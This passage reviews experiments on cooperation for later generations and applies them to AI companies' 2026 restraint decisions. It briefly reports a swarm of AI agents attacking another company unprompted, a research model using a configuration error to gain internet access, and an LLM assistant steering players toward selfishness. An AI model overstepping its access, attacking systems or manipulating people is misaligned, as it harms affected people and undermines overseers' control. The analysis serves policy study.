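Hurlstone and colleagues tried to make players in the collective-risk game care more by having them read short texts. In ten of the groups that played for trees, players read three texts of about 250 words, each with a picture, one before each of rounds 1, 4 and 7. The order varied between groups. Earlier research had linked each text to the wish to leave a good legacy. The first is about death, and says that life is short but our actions remain as a gift or a burden to others. The second is about power, and describes later generations as voiceless and completely at our mercy. The third is about repaying the past, and describes the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War and invites readers to do something similar for their own descendants.

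Seven of these ten groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten that played for trees without reading anything. Their average total was 105.20 dollars, compared with 77.20 dollars. Players paid nothing 17.7 times per group instead of 28.9, and paid the fair share 32.0 times instead of 23.6.

Hurlstone and colleagues report a p-value of 0.033 for the difference in how many groups succeeded. Their method relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few groups. An exact test gives about 0.07, and a comparison of the average totals gives about 0.08. The texts probably helped, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that groups cooperate less when the reward is trees instead of cash.

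The paper also overstates its precision about which text worked best, and the percentages it gives for the individual texts are wrong. They divide the increase by what groups paid after reading the text, when they should divide it by what groups paid without one. On the paper's own baseline of 23.16 dollars, the three increases would be 38%, 47% and 69%. This baseline is also slightly too low, because it covers three rounds, while the text that a group read last had four rounds in which to work. Dividing the average total without texts by three gives a fairer baseline of 25.73 dollars:

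| Text | Average paid by a group before the next text or the end | Increase as published | Increase over 25.73 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 32.00 dollars | 28% | 24% |
| Power over later generations | 34.00 dollars | 32% | 32% |
| Repaying the past | 39.20 dollars | 41% | 52% |

The text about repaying the past had the best average, but the averages are too uncertain to support a ranking. With ten groups and three texts, the longer final period also could not be split equally, so at least one text had an advantage.

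The reason the texts worked is less clear. Hurlstone and colleagues had no groups read neutral texts, citing limits of time and money. All three texts openly urge readers to act on climate change, so some players may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The texts also overlap, since the one about power begins with what earlier generations left us.

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that the texts may also have raised players' confidence in one another. Conditional cooperators who found a text moving could expect their partners to be moved too. This would explain why the texts mainly increased fair-share payments, while payments of 4 dollars rose only from 7.5 to 10.3 per group. If that is right, the texts strengthened both concern and confidence, and would work less well on people who read them alone.

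The effect may not last. Fair-share payments declined over the ten rounds, more steeply than in the groups that played for cash, and zero payments gradually became more common, even though players read a new text every few rounds. The reward was also unusually concrete, with 72 trees and a named charity. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, Wade-Benzoni's 2008 study found that people leave less to others when the benefit is uncertain, so a vaguer legacy might inspire fewer sacrifices. They see messages as a way to build support for stronger measures, not as a replacement for them.

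In the second part of their experiment in Pakistan, Alvi and colleagues also told students about the dangers of climate change and how much individuals can do about it. Five of 11 pairs then chose trees over getting their money back, compared with one of 11 pairs in the first part. This is weak evidence that the message worked, because a difference this large would arise about 15% of the time even if nothing had changed between the two parts. The parts also differed in other ways, since the second group of students used their own money instead of money from the researchers, and the researchers no longer doubled it.

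### Our nature, our legacy

*The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* (Zha, Li and Zhang, 2026) compared its texts with neutral ones. Participants recruited online in China played a version of the intergenerational goods game, each with 10 tokens and two virtual partners. If the three together put at least 15 tokens into a "forest" account, the next generation received resources to continue the game. Each player's fair share was therefore 5 tokens.

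In the first experiment, 180 participants read a description of nature. One version repeatedly used the word "our" to suggest that nature belongs to everyone together, and the other was neutral. Those who read about "our" nature gave 6.74 tokens on average, and those who read the neutral version gave 6.30 (p = 0.047).

In the second experiment, 230 participants did a writing task. Those who wrote about making a lasting difference to later people gave 6.48 tokens on average, those who wrote about being remembered well gave 6.01, and a control group gave 5.67. Only the first group gave significantly more than the control group. This makes sense because nobody would learn who had given what, whereas generous players in the Hamburg experiment on reputation had an audience that could reward them.

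These effects are small. The word "our" added 0.44 tokens, less than the 0.63-token gap between the two control groups, which differed only in what participants read or wrote beforehand and in who happened to take part. Participants in every group gave more than the fair share on average, so it is unclear whether the extra tokens would save more pools. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that participants lost little by giving up tokens and that a short text may have no lasting effect.

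### Speaking for the next generation

A player can also make the case for later generations himself. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested this in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, using the same kind of choice as Imada and colleagues. A player who takes *X* instead of *X* − *D* leaves every later generation *D* less to choose from, so *X* ÷ *D* selfish generations would use up the resource. With the 3,600 points (*X*) and 900 points (*D*) in Imada and colleagues' first study, nothing would be left after four.

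Each participant made this choice in 36 situations, with different ratios and different histories of what earlier generations had done. Of the 97 participants, 55 simply chose. The other 42 first imagined that they belonged to the next generation and stated what they would want the present one to do. They then returned to their own position and made the real choice. The table shows how often people made the sacrifice:

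| Participants | Simply chose | First spoke for the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 45% |
| Those who tend to consider other people's earnings | 45% | 56% |
| Those who mainly consider their own earnings | 20% | 39% |

Shahen and colleagues first report a test that treats the 3,492 choices as independent, even though each person made 36 of them. When they compared people instead, the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.072). But this comparison put the method at a disadvantage, because only 33% of those who spoke for the next generation were people who tend to consider others, compared with 55% of those who simply chose. Once Shahen and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated effect rose to 16 percentage points and became clearly significant.

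Imagining the next generation helped most when the resource was close to running out. People who simply chose were less willing to make the sacrifice then, perhaps because they thought the resource was lost anyway. Among those who had first spoken for the next generation, willingness hardly changed. Both groups were slightly less willing to hold back when earlier generations had been selfish.

People may find it uncomfortable to ask others for a sacrifice and then refuse to make it themselves. The request may also have shown participants what the researchers hoped for. Bosetti and colleagues found a similar improvement after only asking players to guess what their successors would do, so it may not matter exactly how people come to think about the next generation.

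In a related approach, called imaginary future generations, one member of a group represents later people. Shahen and colleagues report that Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with groups of three, and that groups with such a representative chose the sustainable option more often. But representatives made no difference in field experiments that Shahrier and colleagues ran with the general public in Bangladesh. The researchers then asked all the members to imagine themselves in the next generation before deciding, which increased sustainable choices.

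The two sets of experiments differ in country, participants and setting, so we cannot be sure why the deputy failed in Bangladesh. One possible reason is that a deputy can only argue, which has little effect if the other two members do not want to listen, whereas nobody needs convincing if all three have just spoken for the next generation.

The Bangladeshi results also suggest that a group's decision depends heavily on who its members are. Rural groups chose the sustainable option more often than urban groups, which Shahrier and colleagues attribute to rural areas having more people who tend to consider others. Communication usually increases cooperation in ordinary social dilemmas, where the people who would be harmed can join the conversation. When those people are absent, a group can just as easily agree to take the larger sum.

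There is little evidence on whether discussion makes people give up more for later generations. The group experiments, as Shahen and colleagues describe them, changed who spoke for later people or what members thought about first, so they do not show the effect of discussion alone. Inoue and colleagues report that about 30% of groups choose the smaller sum in such games, close to the 34% of individual choices that favored the next generation. These figures come from different participants and payoffs, but nothing in them suggests that groups are naturally more far-sighted than individuals.

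### Arguments from a chatbot

Hurlstone and colleagues showed everyone the same texts, but Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, used a language model to adapt its arguments to each player. Their 1,283 participants, recruited online, played a collective-risk game for five rounds, usually in groups of five. Each round, every player received 10 tokens and could give any number to the group. The target was 6 tokens per player. If the group missed it, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept.

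The players in this game benefit from cooperation themselves, and immediately. Each keeps 4 tokens if everyone gives 6, but only 2 on average if nobody gives anything. The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot can help people protect their own money together, not whether it can persuade them to sacrifice for later generations.

In some groups, players first stated how much they would give, then chatted with the assistant for at least 30 seconds and made a final decision. The researchers instructed the assistant to encourage either giving or selfishness. In half of these groups, it also adapted its arguments to how much weight the player gave other people's earnings in an earlier test. Other groups instead read a short fixed message, which explained, for example, that some players must give more than their fair share to make up for others.

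| Groups | Rounds in which the group met the target (of 5) | Average contribution (of 10 tokens) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Assistant encourages giving, same approach for everyone | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Assistant encourages giving, adapted to the player | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Assistant encourages selfishness, same approach for everyone | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
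| Assistant encourages selfishness, adapted to the player | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The fixed message made almost no difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that any text would have helped Hurlstone's groups, although his texts were much longer and appealed to conscience, while the fixed message was about strategy. The assistant that encouraged giving added about half a successful round per game. Most of this gain came from the first round, and the effect then faded even though players kept talking to the assistant. Adapting the arguments to the player brought no overall gain when the aim was to increase giving.

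Encouraging selfishness had a larger effect than encouraging giving, and the effect lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to entrench selfish behaviour than cooperation. The sizes of the effects are not good evidence for this, because groups without a message already met the target in an average of 3.75 of five rounds. Encouraging giving could therefore add at most 1.25 successful rounds, while encouraging selfishness could remove up to 3.75. The assistants that encouraged giving achieved 36% to 43% of the possible gain, and those that encouraged selfishness caused 32% to 46% of the possible loss. The selfish assistant also suggested larger changes, typically giving 2 to 3 tokens less, while the one that encouraged giving suggested about 1 token more.

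The difference in how long the effects lasted is better evidence for Møller and colleagues' conclusion. In the groups with the adapted selfish assistant, the average contribution fell by only 14%, but the number of successful rounds fell by almost half because small reductions made groups miss the target. Players then received smaller bonuses, yet most of the effect remained. In a game where only later generations lose, players would not even have smaller bonuses as a sign that the advice was bad.

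## How far do the results carry from the laboratory to governments and companies?

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, an online worker or a member of the public who gave up a few euros or dollars of their own. Governments and companies decide about far larger sums on behalf of other people, often without knowing how much restraint is enough. If these differences change how people behave, even a well-run experiment may be a poor guide to such decisions.

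### Seven differences between games and climate policy

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, looked for such differences systematically. They work at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, which published their review as a working paper, before peer review. From 1,266 search results they kept 165 studies that used economic games to examine cooperation on the climate. Of these, 67 used a game with a target, 61 a public goods game and 23 a game about a shared resource. They name seven ways in which the games usually differ from real climate policy:

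| In most games | In climate policy | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Players start from scratch | People already know that others are doing too little | 148 began without any earlier cooperation |
| The problem is climate change in general | People make choices about travel, heating, food or farming | 112 had a general goal, 38 a specific policy area |
| Players receive the common benefit as private money | Everyone shares a liveable climate | 35 paid for something real, such as trees or carbon credits |
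| Players cooperate by giving money | People must often do without something, such as a flight | 107 involved giving, 31 taking |
| Players decide directly about the climate | Emissions are a side effect of other decisions | 101 had direct choices, 38 side effects |
| The group tries to prevent one catastrophe | Damage has begun and varies with time and place | 70 had a catastrophe to avert |
| Everyone cooperates in the same way | Drivers, farmers and firms must do different things | 41 had inequality, but not different kinds of action |

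These counts cover climate games in general, only some of which delay the benefit. The list includes the 2013 climate game and its Australian replication, but not the intergenerational goods game. The first difference applies less to that game, because every generation after the first inherits the results of earlier choices.

Of the ways ordinary climate games differ from real decisions, paying the benefit to the players themselves probably matters most when benefits come late. It gives players a selfish reason to cooperate that they lack if only later people gain, so lessons about coordination from these games may fail when the beneficiaries are not yet born. Using a single catastrophe also matters, because it hides when the damage comes and who suffers it. Martin and colleagues discuss delay as part of this problem, and point out that the victims are often people's future selves or future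 generations. It also matters that players decide directly about the climate, since people easily overlook damage decades away unless an experimenter points it out.

The other differences affect short-term and long-term problems alike, but some of them suggest that the games overstate how much people will give up. According to Martin and colleagues, Schütze and Wichardt found that people contributed less, and more of them contributed nothing, when they had to give effort instead of money. Cloos and others found tentative evidence that groups reach a target less easily when players can also take from the common fund.

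### Who the later people are

Later generations in the laboratory are usually strangers who play minutes or days after the present players, often at the same university or on the same website. Players can picture them easily and know that they will want money, whereas people born in 2150 are harder to imagine and nobody knows exactly what they will need. The staff in Wade-Benzoni's study left less to people taking part six months later than to people taking part the same day. Japanese participants in the study by Imada and colleagues were half as likely to hold back for Chinese successors as for Japanese ones. If most of the benefits of climate protection go to people in poorer countries, as Schelling expected, the games probably overstate what people in rich countries will give up for them.

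The bias may be in the opposite direction when the beneficiaries are people's own children. Hauser and colleagues also expect more cooperation if players learn how long a resource has already lasted, and less if there is inequality or uncertainty.

Laboratory successors are also no richer than the players, whereas real ones probably will be. If people give less to the better off, the games should overstate real cooperation, but the direction of the bias is uncertain because the two experiments that varied successors' wealth gave conflicting results. Students in Hawaii spared their followers a loss but hardly paid to make them richer, while players in Bonn showed the most restraint when their successors would be richer anyway.

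### Small sums

Players gave up about 50 cents by taking only their fair share in the intergenerational goods game, and 20 euros by paying their fair share in the German climate game. Some people may give up such sums for the satisfaction of doing the right thing. That satisfaction need not grow with the amount, so someone who gives 20 euros might refuse to give 2,000. But the benefits in the games are also small, and a person who doesn't care whether a stranger gets another dollar might make a real effort to save a town from flooding.

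The evidence on larger sums is encouraging but indirect. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) describes a study by Andre and others in which Americans received 450 dollars and could donate any part of it to a charity that fights climate change. They gave 225 dollars on average, so people can still be generous when hundreds of dollars are at stake. But this was unexpected money from researchers, which people probably give away more easily than their wages. The donors also didn't depend on anyone else's cooperation.

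Surveys are an even weaker guide to what people would pay. In a United Nations survey of 73,000 people in 77 countries, 80% wanted their governments to do more about climate change. Hauser doubts that as many would agree to act themselves.

### A target that everyone knows

Players usually know exactly how much their group must pay and what happens if it fails. A short calculation shows how much this helps them. Suppose that the target in the 2008 climate game could lie anywhere between 0 and 240 euros, with equal probability, and that a group that misses it still has a 90% chance of losing everything. If each of the six players pays *c* euros, each keeps the rest of his money with a probability of

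0.1 + 0.0225 × *c*.

The group does best if each player pays about 17.80 euros, close to the fair share of 20 in the original game. But one more euro from a single player now raises everyone's chance of keeping their remaining money by only 0.375 percentage points. If all six players are selfish and decide once instead of over ten rounds, each pays only about 1.90 euros. In the original game, a selfish player had a good reason to pay his share if he expected the others to pay theirs. An uncertain target removes most of that reason, so experiments with a known target probably make groups look better at averting disasters than they are.

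The effect is different when only later generations gain. If the limit in the intergenerational goods game could be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, a player who took 10 units instead of 20 would raise the pool's chance of survival by ten percentage points, whatever his partners did. A greedy partner could no longer make his restraint pointless. But if he expected the next generation to take everything, he should hold back only if he valued a unit for later players at 125% or more of a unit for himself. If he knew the limit and was certain his restraint would save the pool, 12.5% would be enough. The study by Balmford and colleagues suggests that a binding vote can still protect the pool when the limit is ambiguous, so uncertainty about the limit should weaken the case for individual restraint more than the case for voting.

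Players also understand their situation better than most citizens do. Researchers often screen players to make sure they understand the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, as Martin and colleagues note, people often do not know which of their habits cause emissions or how large those emissions are.

### Deciding for other people

Players in these games usually decide for themselves and answer to nobody, while ministers and chief executives decide for others and can lose their jobs. Few researchers have studied people in such positions. Of the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed, 92 used only students, and 21 recruited people with a direct connection to the problem, such as climate policy-makers or people who work in affected industries.

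İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, varied accountability directly. They divided twelve people into four teams of three, and each team elected a delegate. The delegates decided how much to contribute in a game where everyone could lose money if the total fell short of a target. In some versions, the two other team members made non-binding suggestions about how much their delegate should contribute. Delegates who received these suggestions contributed significantly less than people who represented only themselves, because they gave more weight to the lower of the two. In an earlier version, Iris, Lee and Tavoni (2016) reported that delegation without such messages reduced contributions only slightly.

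Suppose half of people want to pay the fair share and the other half want to pay nothing. If a delegate followed the lower of two suggestions, he would pay nothing three times out of four. This rule is harsher than a median vote, which ignores the most extreme wishes on both sides.

Team members in this experiment shared the delegate's earnings, so they had a selfish reason to want the target met. Voters who gain nothing from a sacrifice would have less reason to ask for one, and later generations cannot send suggestions. Accountability to present voters may therefore weaken restraint further, and governments probably show less restraint than the independent players did in the games. The leaders in the study by Inoue and colleagues did earn a better reputation by sparing the next group, but the people who rated them lost only imaginary money.

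Unlike voters or the players in the experiments, a manager who spends money to benefit people in the future must justify it to owners who could have kept it, and competitors who spend nothing can charge lower prices. On the other hand, owners can sell their shares, and the price reflects what buyers expect the company to earn later. If a company alone owns a forest, its present owners can profit from preserving it even if they sell before the harvest, much like the players whom Sherstyuk and colleagues paid for their successors' earnings. This incentive covers only benefits that the company itself will collect, so it does little to protect the atmosphere or a fishery open to everyone. None of the experiments tested real companies.

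### Democracy and energy policy in 128 countries

Hauser and colleagues made one comparison outside the laboratory. They compared the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2012 Democracy Index, which rates countries on 60 items, with a 2013 index of how sustainable each country's energy system is. Across 128 countries, more democratic countries tended to have more sustainable energy systems. Democracy scores accounted statistically for 36% of the variation in energy sustainability (R² = 0.36).

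The energy index is a poor measure of concern for later generations. It combines the environmental side of energy policy with secure supply and affordable energy, which both benefit people alive today. A rich democracy with reliable power stations could therefore score well without giving up anything for its descendants. Hauser and colleagues also analysed the environmental part on its own, and its R² was only 0.21.

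Wealth and good administration could explain much of the rest. When the researchers allowed for seven other characteristics of countries, including national income, inequality, literacy and corruption, each additional point on the Democracy Index went with 0.21 more points on the overall energy index, down from 0.59. The best evidence in the researchers' favour is that the link between democracy and the environmental part of the index remained as strong as before (0.66 against 0.65).

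It still leaves out some obvious causes. *Technocrats vs. tipping points*, a later study of national climate policies, considers democracy alongside other factors, such as coal's share of electricity, fossil fuel subsidies and how well political parties represent environmental views. A country that depends on oil income might have both an authoritarian government and little interest in replacing oil, without one causing the other.

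Even if democracy caused better energy policy, this would not show that voting protects the future as it did in the game. The Democracy Index also covers civil liberties, political culture and how well the government works, and any of these could explain the better policy. Voters may also want efficient heating and clean air for themselves, whereas selfish voters in the intergenerational goods game would empty the pool. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is preliminary and cannot establish a cause. A stronger test would follow the same countries as they became more or less democratic, and look at policies that require sacrifices from present voters and benefit only their successors.

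### What a game can establish

The weaknesses of the 128-country comparison are also the best argument for experiments. Countries choose their own institutions and treaties, so the members of a treaty may all keep their promises only because they promised what they already planned to do. In the intergenerational goods game, the experimenters chose at random which players could vote. All conditions had the same stakes and kind of participants, so a difference as large as 20 saved pools against 4 must be due to the voting rule and its instructions.

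Experimenters also know how much each player should take. If the fair share is 10 units, a player who takes 20 has plainly taken too much, whereas nobody can observe how much a country would have emitted without a treaty. Experimenters can see what happens to later generations within weeks, and they can repeat the same scenario twenty times, which is impossible with the real climate.

Experimental games can separate motives that look the same from outside. Bayle and colleagues partly did this by letting one person decide alone, but researchers observing a treaty cannot change the conditions in this way. *When money is not enough* similarly criticizes research on sustainable choices for often relying on observational data and examining people's attitudes more than their behaviour.

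Experiments cannot reliably show how much people will sacrifice outside the laboratory. Martin and colleagues cite two studies that compared people's cooperation in games with their donations for carbon credits, and conclude that cooperation in games may not predict donations well. This is a serious problem when researchers use a game to measure a person's generosity, but less of one when they compare two rules, because the same rule could help both generous and less generous groups, though by different amounts.

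Martin and colleagues suggest asking whether a game gives players the same basic incentives and information as the policy problem. By this test, the voting experiment is a fair model of a national fishing limit that a government can enforce, if scientists know roughly how much fish people can catch without depleting the stock. It is a poor model of a climate treaty that any state can leave.

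## Is restraint in AI development a problem of the same kind?

Martin and colleagues' test of whether a game fits a policy problem also applies to AI restraint, which means slowing, pausing or forgoing the development or release of an AI system to reduce risk. A company that holds back loses sales and some of its lead over rivals right away. The benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that may come later and would harm many other people. This resembles the climate games, but people disagree about how near the danger from AI is, and which game fits depends on how near it is.

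### What companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a voluntary safety policy for more than two years. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it released a new version of the policy that dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Its main justification was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down while others did not.

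This is how a conditional cooperator reasons in a public goods game. The change was also smaller than it looks, because the earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which speeds up progress, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk if developers used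 the time to make their systems safer.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

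On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

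| Restraint | Length | Cost that the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | February to June | Probably a large part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days | "A real competitive cost" |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | A "very substantial" delay in a close race |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model for research on capabilities | 14 days per model | None reported yet |

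The first cost comes from a post by Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article. OpenAI's statement appears in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). For the third, StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

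The companies are judging their own sacrifices, and they have reasons to make them sound large. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article on the Ukrainian news site UA.News, reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, which will make up for part of it. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not treat six weeks as a serious loss, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

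### The date of the danger decides the game

Suppose that a company, or the person who runs it, discounts future benefits by 5% a year. A benefit three years away then keeps about 86% of its value and one 25 years away about 30%. The break-even value of the reward in the 2013 climate game was about 0.49, so we can work out how sure a player would have to be of the others if the reward came as late as the danger from AI:

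| Time until the danger | Value today of one euro saved then | Confidence in the others needed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 euros | 52% |
| 3 years | 0.86 euros | 57% |
| 10 years | 0.61 euros | 80% |
| 14 to 15 years | 0.49 euros | 100% |
| 25 years | 0.30 euros | no confidence is enough |

The exact dates depend on the sums in that experiment, and nobody knows the corresponding sums for AI. If restraint required less sacrifice or the loss were greater, restraint would be worthwhile even if the danger came later. But the table shows how much people's forecasts should affect their view of the same decision.

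Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months belongs in the first row. Impatience hardly matters over such a short period, because a loss next year counts for nearly as much as a loss today. The decision-makers will probably still be in their jobs, and the disaster could hit them and their companies. The closest experiment is the game in which the same players receive the reward after a delay. When the delay is this short, that game is nearly the same as the original collective-risk game, where groups failed because their members doubted one another. For people who share this forecast, selfishness towards later generations therefore explains little of the race, but doubt about rivals could explain a lot.

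The last row applies to someone who expects dangerous systems only around the middle of the century. At a discount rate of 5%, self-interest no longer justifies contributing the fair share, and many companies require a return higher than 5%. At 15% a year, a benefit 25 years away is worth only 3% of its nominal value. By then, today's managers will mostly have retired and the shareholders will have sold, so for them the game resembles the intergenerational goods game.

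Experiments in which only later generations benefit are still an imperfect match for AI restraint if the danger is 25 years away, because most people now in their thirties will be alive then. Present and later people would both gain from restraint, as in the experiment in Singapore where players had a chance of inheriting the pool. If the danger is perhaps a century away, only later generations benefit, and Schelling's objection to counting impatience also applies.

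An early sacrifice may also achieve little if the danger is far away, whereas in the climate game a euro counts the same in round 1 as in round 10. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out attacks, and researchers would have learned little about the dangers by studying them. If he is right, restraint is most useful shortly before the danger arrives, and a company that expects it in 25 years has a good reason to wait. It also has an excuse to keep waiting, like the players who put off paying until the last rounds.

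### Rivals gain from restraint

The incentives in a race for customers differ from those in the collective-risk game, because a company that slows down loses some customers to its rivals, while a player who contributes does not make the others better at competing with him.

Two companies share a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one slows down, it gets 30 and the other gets 70. If both slow down, sales come later and each gets 45. A disaster in which both lose everything has a probability of 5% if both hold back, and a probability *q* if at least one of them races. The average earnings of a company are then:

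| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 45 × 0.95 = 42.75 | 30 × (1 − *q*) |
| It races | 70 × (1 − *q*) | 50 × (1 − *q*) |

A company that expects its rival to race should always race too, since 50 is more than 30 and the danger is the same either way. What it should do if the rival holds back depends on *q*:

- If *q* is below about 15%, both companies earn more by racing, even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down.
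- If *q* is between about 15% and 39%, both would be better off if both held back, but each gains by racing while the other waits. This is the dilemma of the ordinary public goods game.
- If *q* is above about 39%, each company prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This is the structure of the collective-risk game at 90% risk, in which trust is enough.

The numbers are invented, but real companies' willingness to hold back also depends on how large they think the danger is. They need an outside authority to enforce restraint if they think the danger is moderate, while credible assurances may be enough if they think it is extreme. A company that believes its own safety work makes the danger small may see no reason to agree to restraint.

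Companies have more reason to race when the disaster is further off. Suppose that *q* is 50%, the sales come now and the disaster comes 25 years later. At a discount rate of 5%, the threatened loss weighs about as much as an immediate danger of 15%. Racing alone is then worth about 60 and joint restraint about 44, so trust is no longer enough and restraint needs enforcement. If the disaster is three years away, joint restraint is still worth more than racing alone (43 against 40).

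One developer may also undo the caution of all the others by building a system that escapes human control. A group in a climate experiment can still reach its target when one member pays nothing, if the others pay more. If each developer independently holds back with a probability of 80%, all of them hold back 51% of the time when there are three and 26% of the time when there are six.

Many people in the industry see their position this way. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" in which less conscientious people would replace anyone who stopped.

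In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks competition can also spread safety practices, and he describes this as a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the Hamburg experiment in which players rewarded people who had given money to protect the climate. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company must stay near the front to have this influence, so it also drives its rivals to build more powerful systems faster. He argues that this is a bad trade if the practices it spreads are inadequate. Neither measures how strong the two effects are.

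### Nobody knows the target

Players in the climate game know that 120 euros will save their money, but estimates of how much restraint AI requires differ widely. Amodei hopes for a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that many years are needed to make the risk very small.

They also disagree about what particular sacrifices achieve. Lifland and his colleagues modelled how far several measures would push back two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all office work:

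| Measure | Delay of automated AI research | Delay of automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days' wait before each new model is used for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days' wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The same model implies that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the waiting periods would have to apply to every new AI model. Even so, if the forecasting model is roughly right, the widely reported pretraining delay gains much less time than the less publicized 14-day waiting rule. Players in a climate game don't face this uncertainty about whether their contributions count.

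An unknown target weakens a selfish player's reason to contribute, as the calculation for the climate game showed. Some of the companies' proposals would help by giving everyone a definite limit. OpenAI suggests capability thresholds that no developer may pass without showing sufficient safeguards. It would base them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this measure has a weakness because laboratories calculate it differently.

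Amodei also prefers thresholds tied to safety measures, while Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is closer to the 50-unit limit in the intergenerational goods game because both limit a quantity, which an inspector can check more easily than the adequacy of a safeguard. But a company can keep within a cap and still build something dangerous. Either kind of limit would give companies a target to coordinate on, but wouldn't show how much restraint is enough.

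### The developers may be among the victims

A player who empties the pool in the intergenerational goods game loses nothing, but an AI developer that shows no restraint might lose its business or, in the worst case, its staff might die with everyone else. Even a selfish company therefore has a reason for caution, which makes AI development more like the collective-risk game than like a problem between generations.

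A developer's self-interest in restraint depends on the kind of disaster. If AI killed everyone, the developers would die too. In the botnet attack that Amodei fears, most of the damage would fall on other companies and their customers, and a developer might consider only its own small share. Liability would give the developer a financial reason to prevent the rest, since it would expect to pay for later damage. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's demand that companies remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own. One reason is that a company can pay no more than it owns, so liability does not deter it from causing damage beyond that sum.

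### What delay costs people now alive

In the games, only the players give something up to cooperate. When AI companies slow down, patients may wait longer for a treatment and workers for a useful tool, though nobody consulted them. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, likewise calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and names scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks among its benefits.

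In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones examines how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer (*η* in the discounting formula). If it loses value quickly, a rich society gains little from becoming richer still and should accept only a small risk. If AI also lengthens lives, people might reasonably accept a much larger risk, because additional years of life do not lose their value in the same way.

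The philosopher Nick Bostrom has supported both sides of the argument, depending on whose interests are counted. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he treated preventing extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, as a global public good that benefits all later generations. He expected the world to invest too little in it, because each state captures only a small part of the benefit and people who do not yet exist cannot pay for it. Because so many people could live in the future, even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a long delay.

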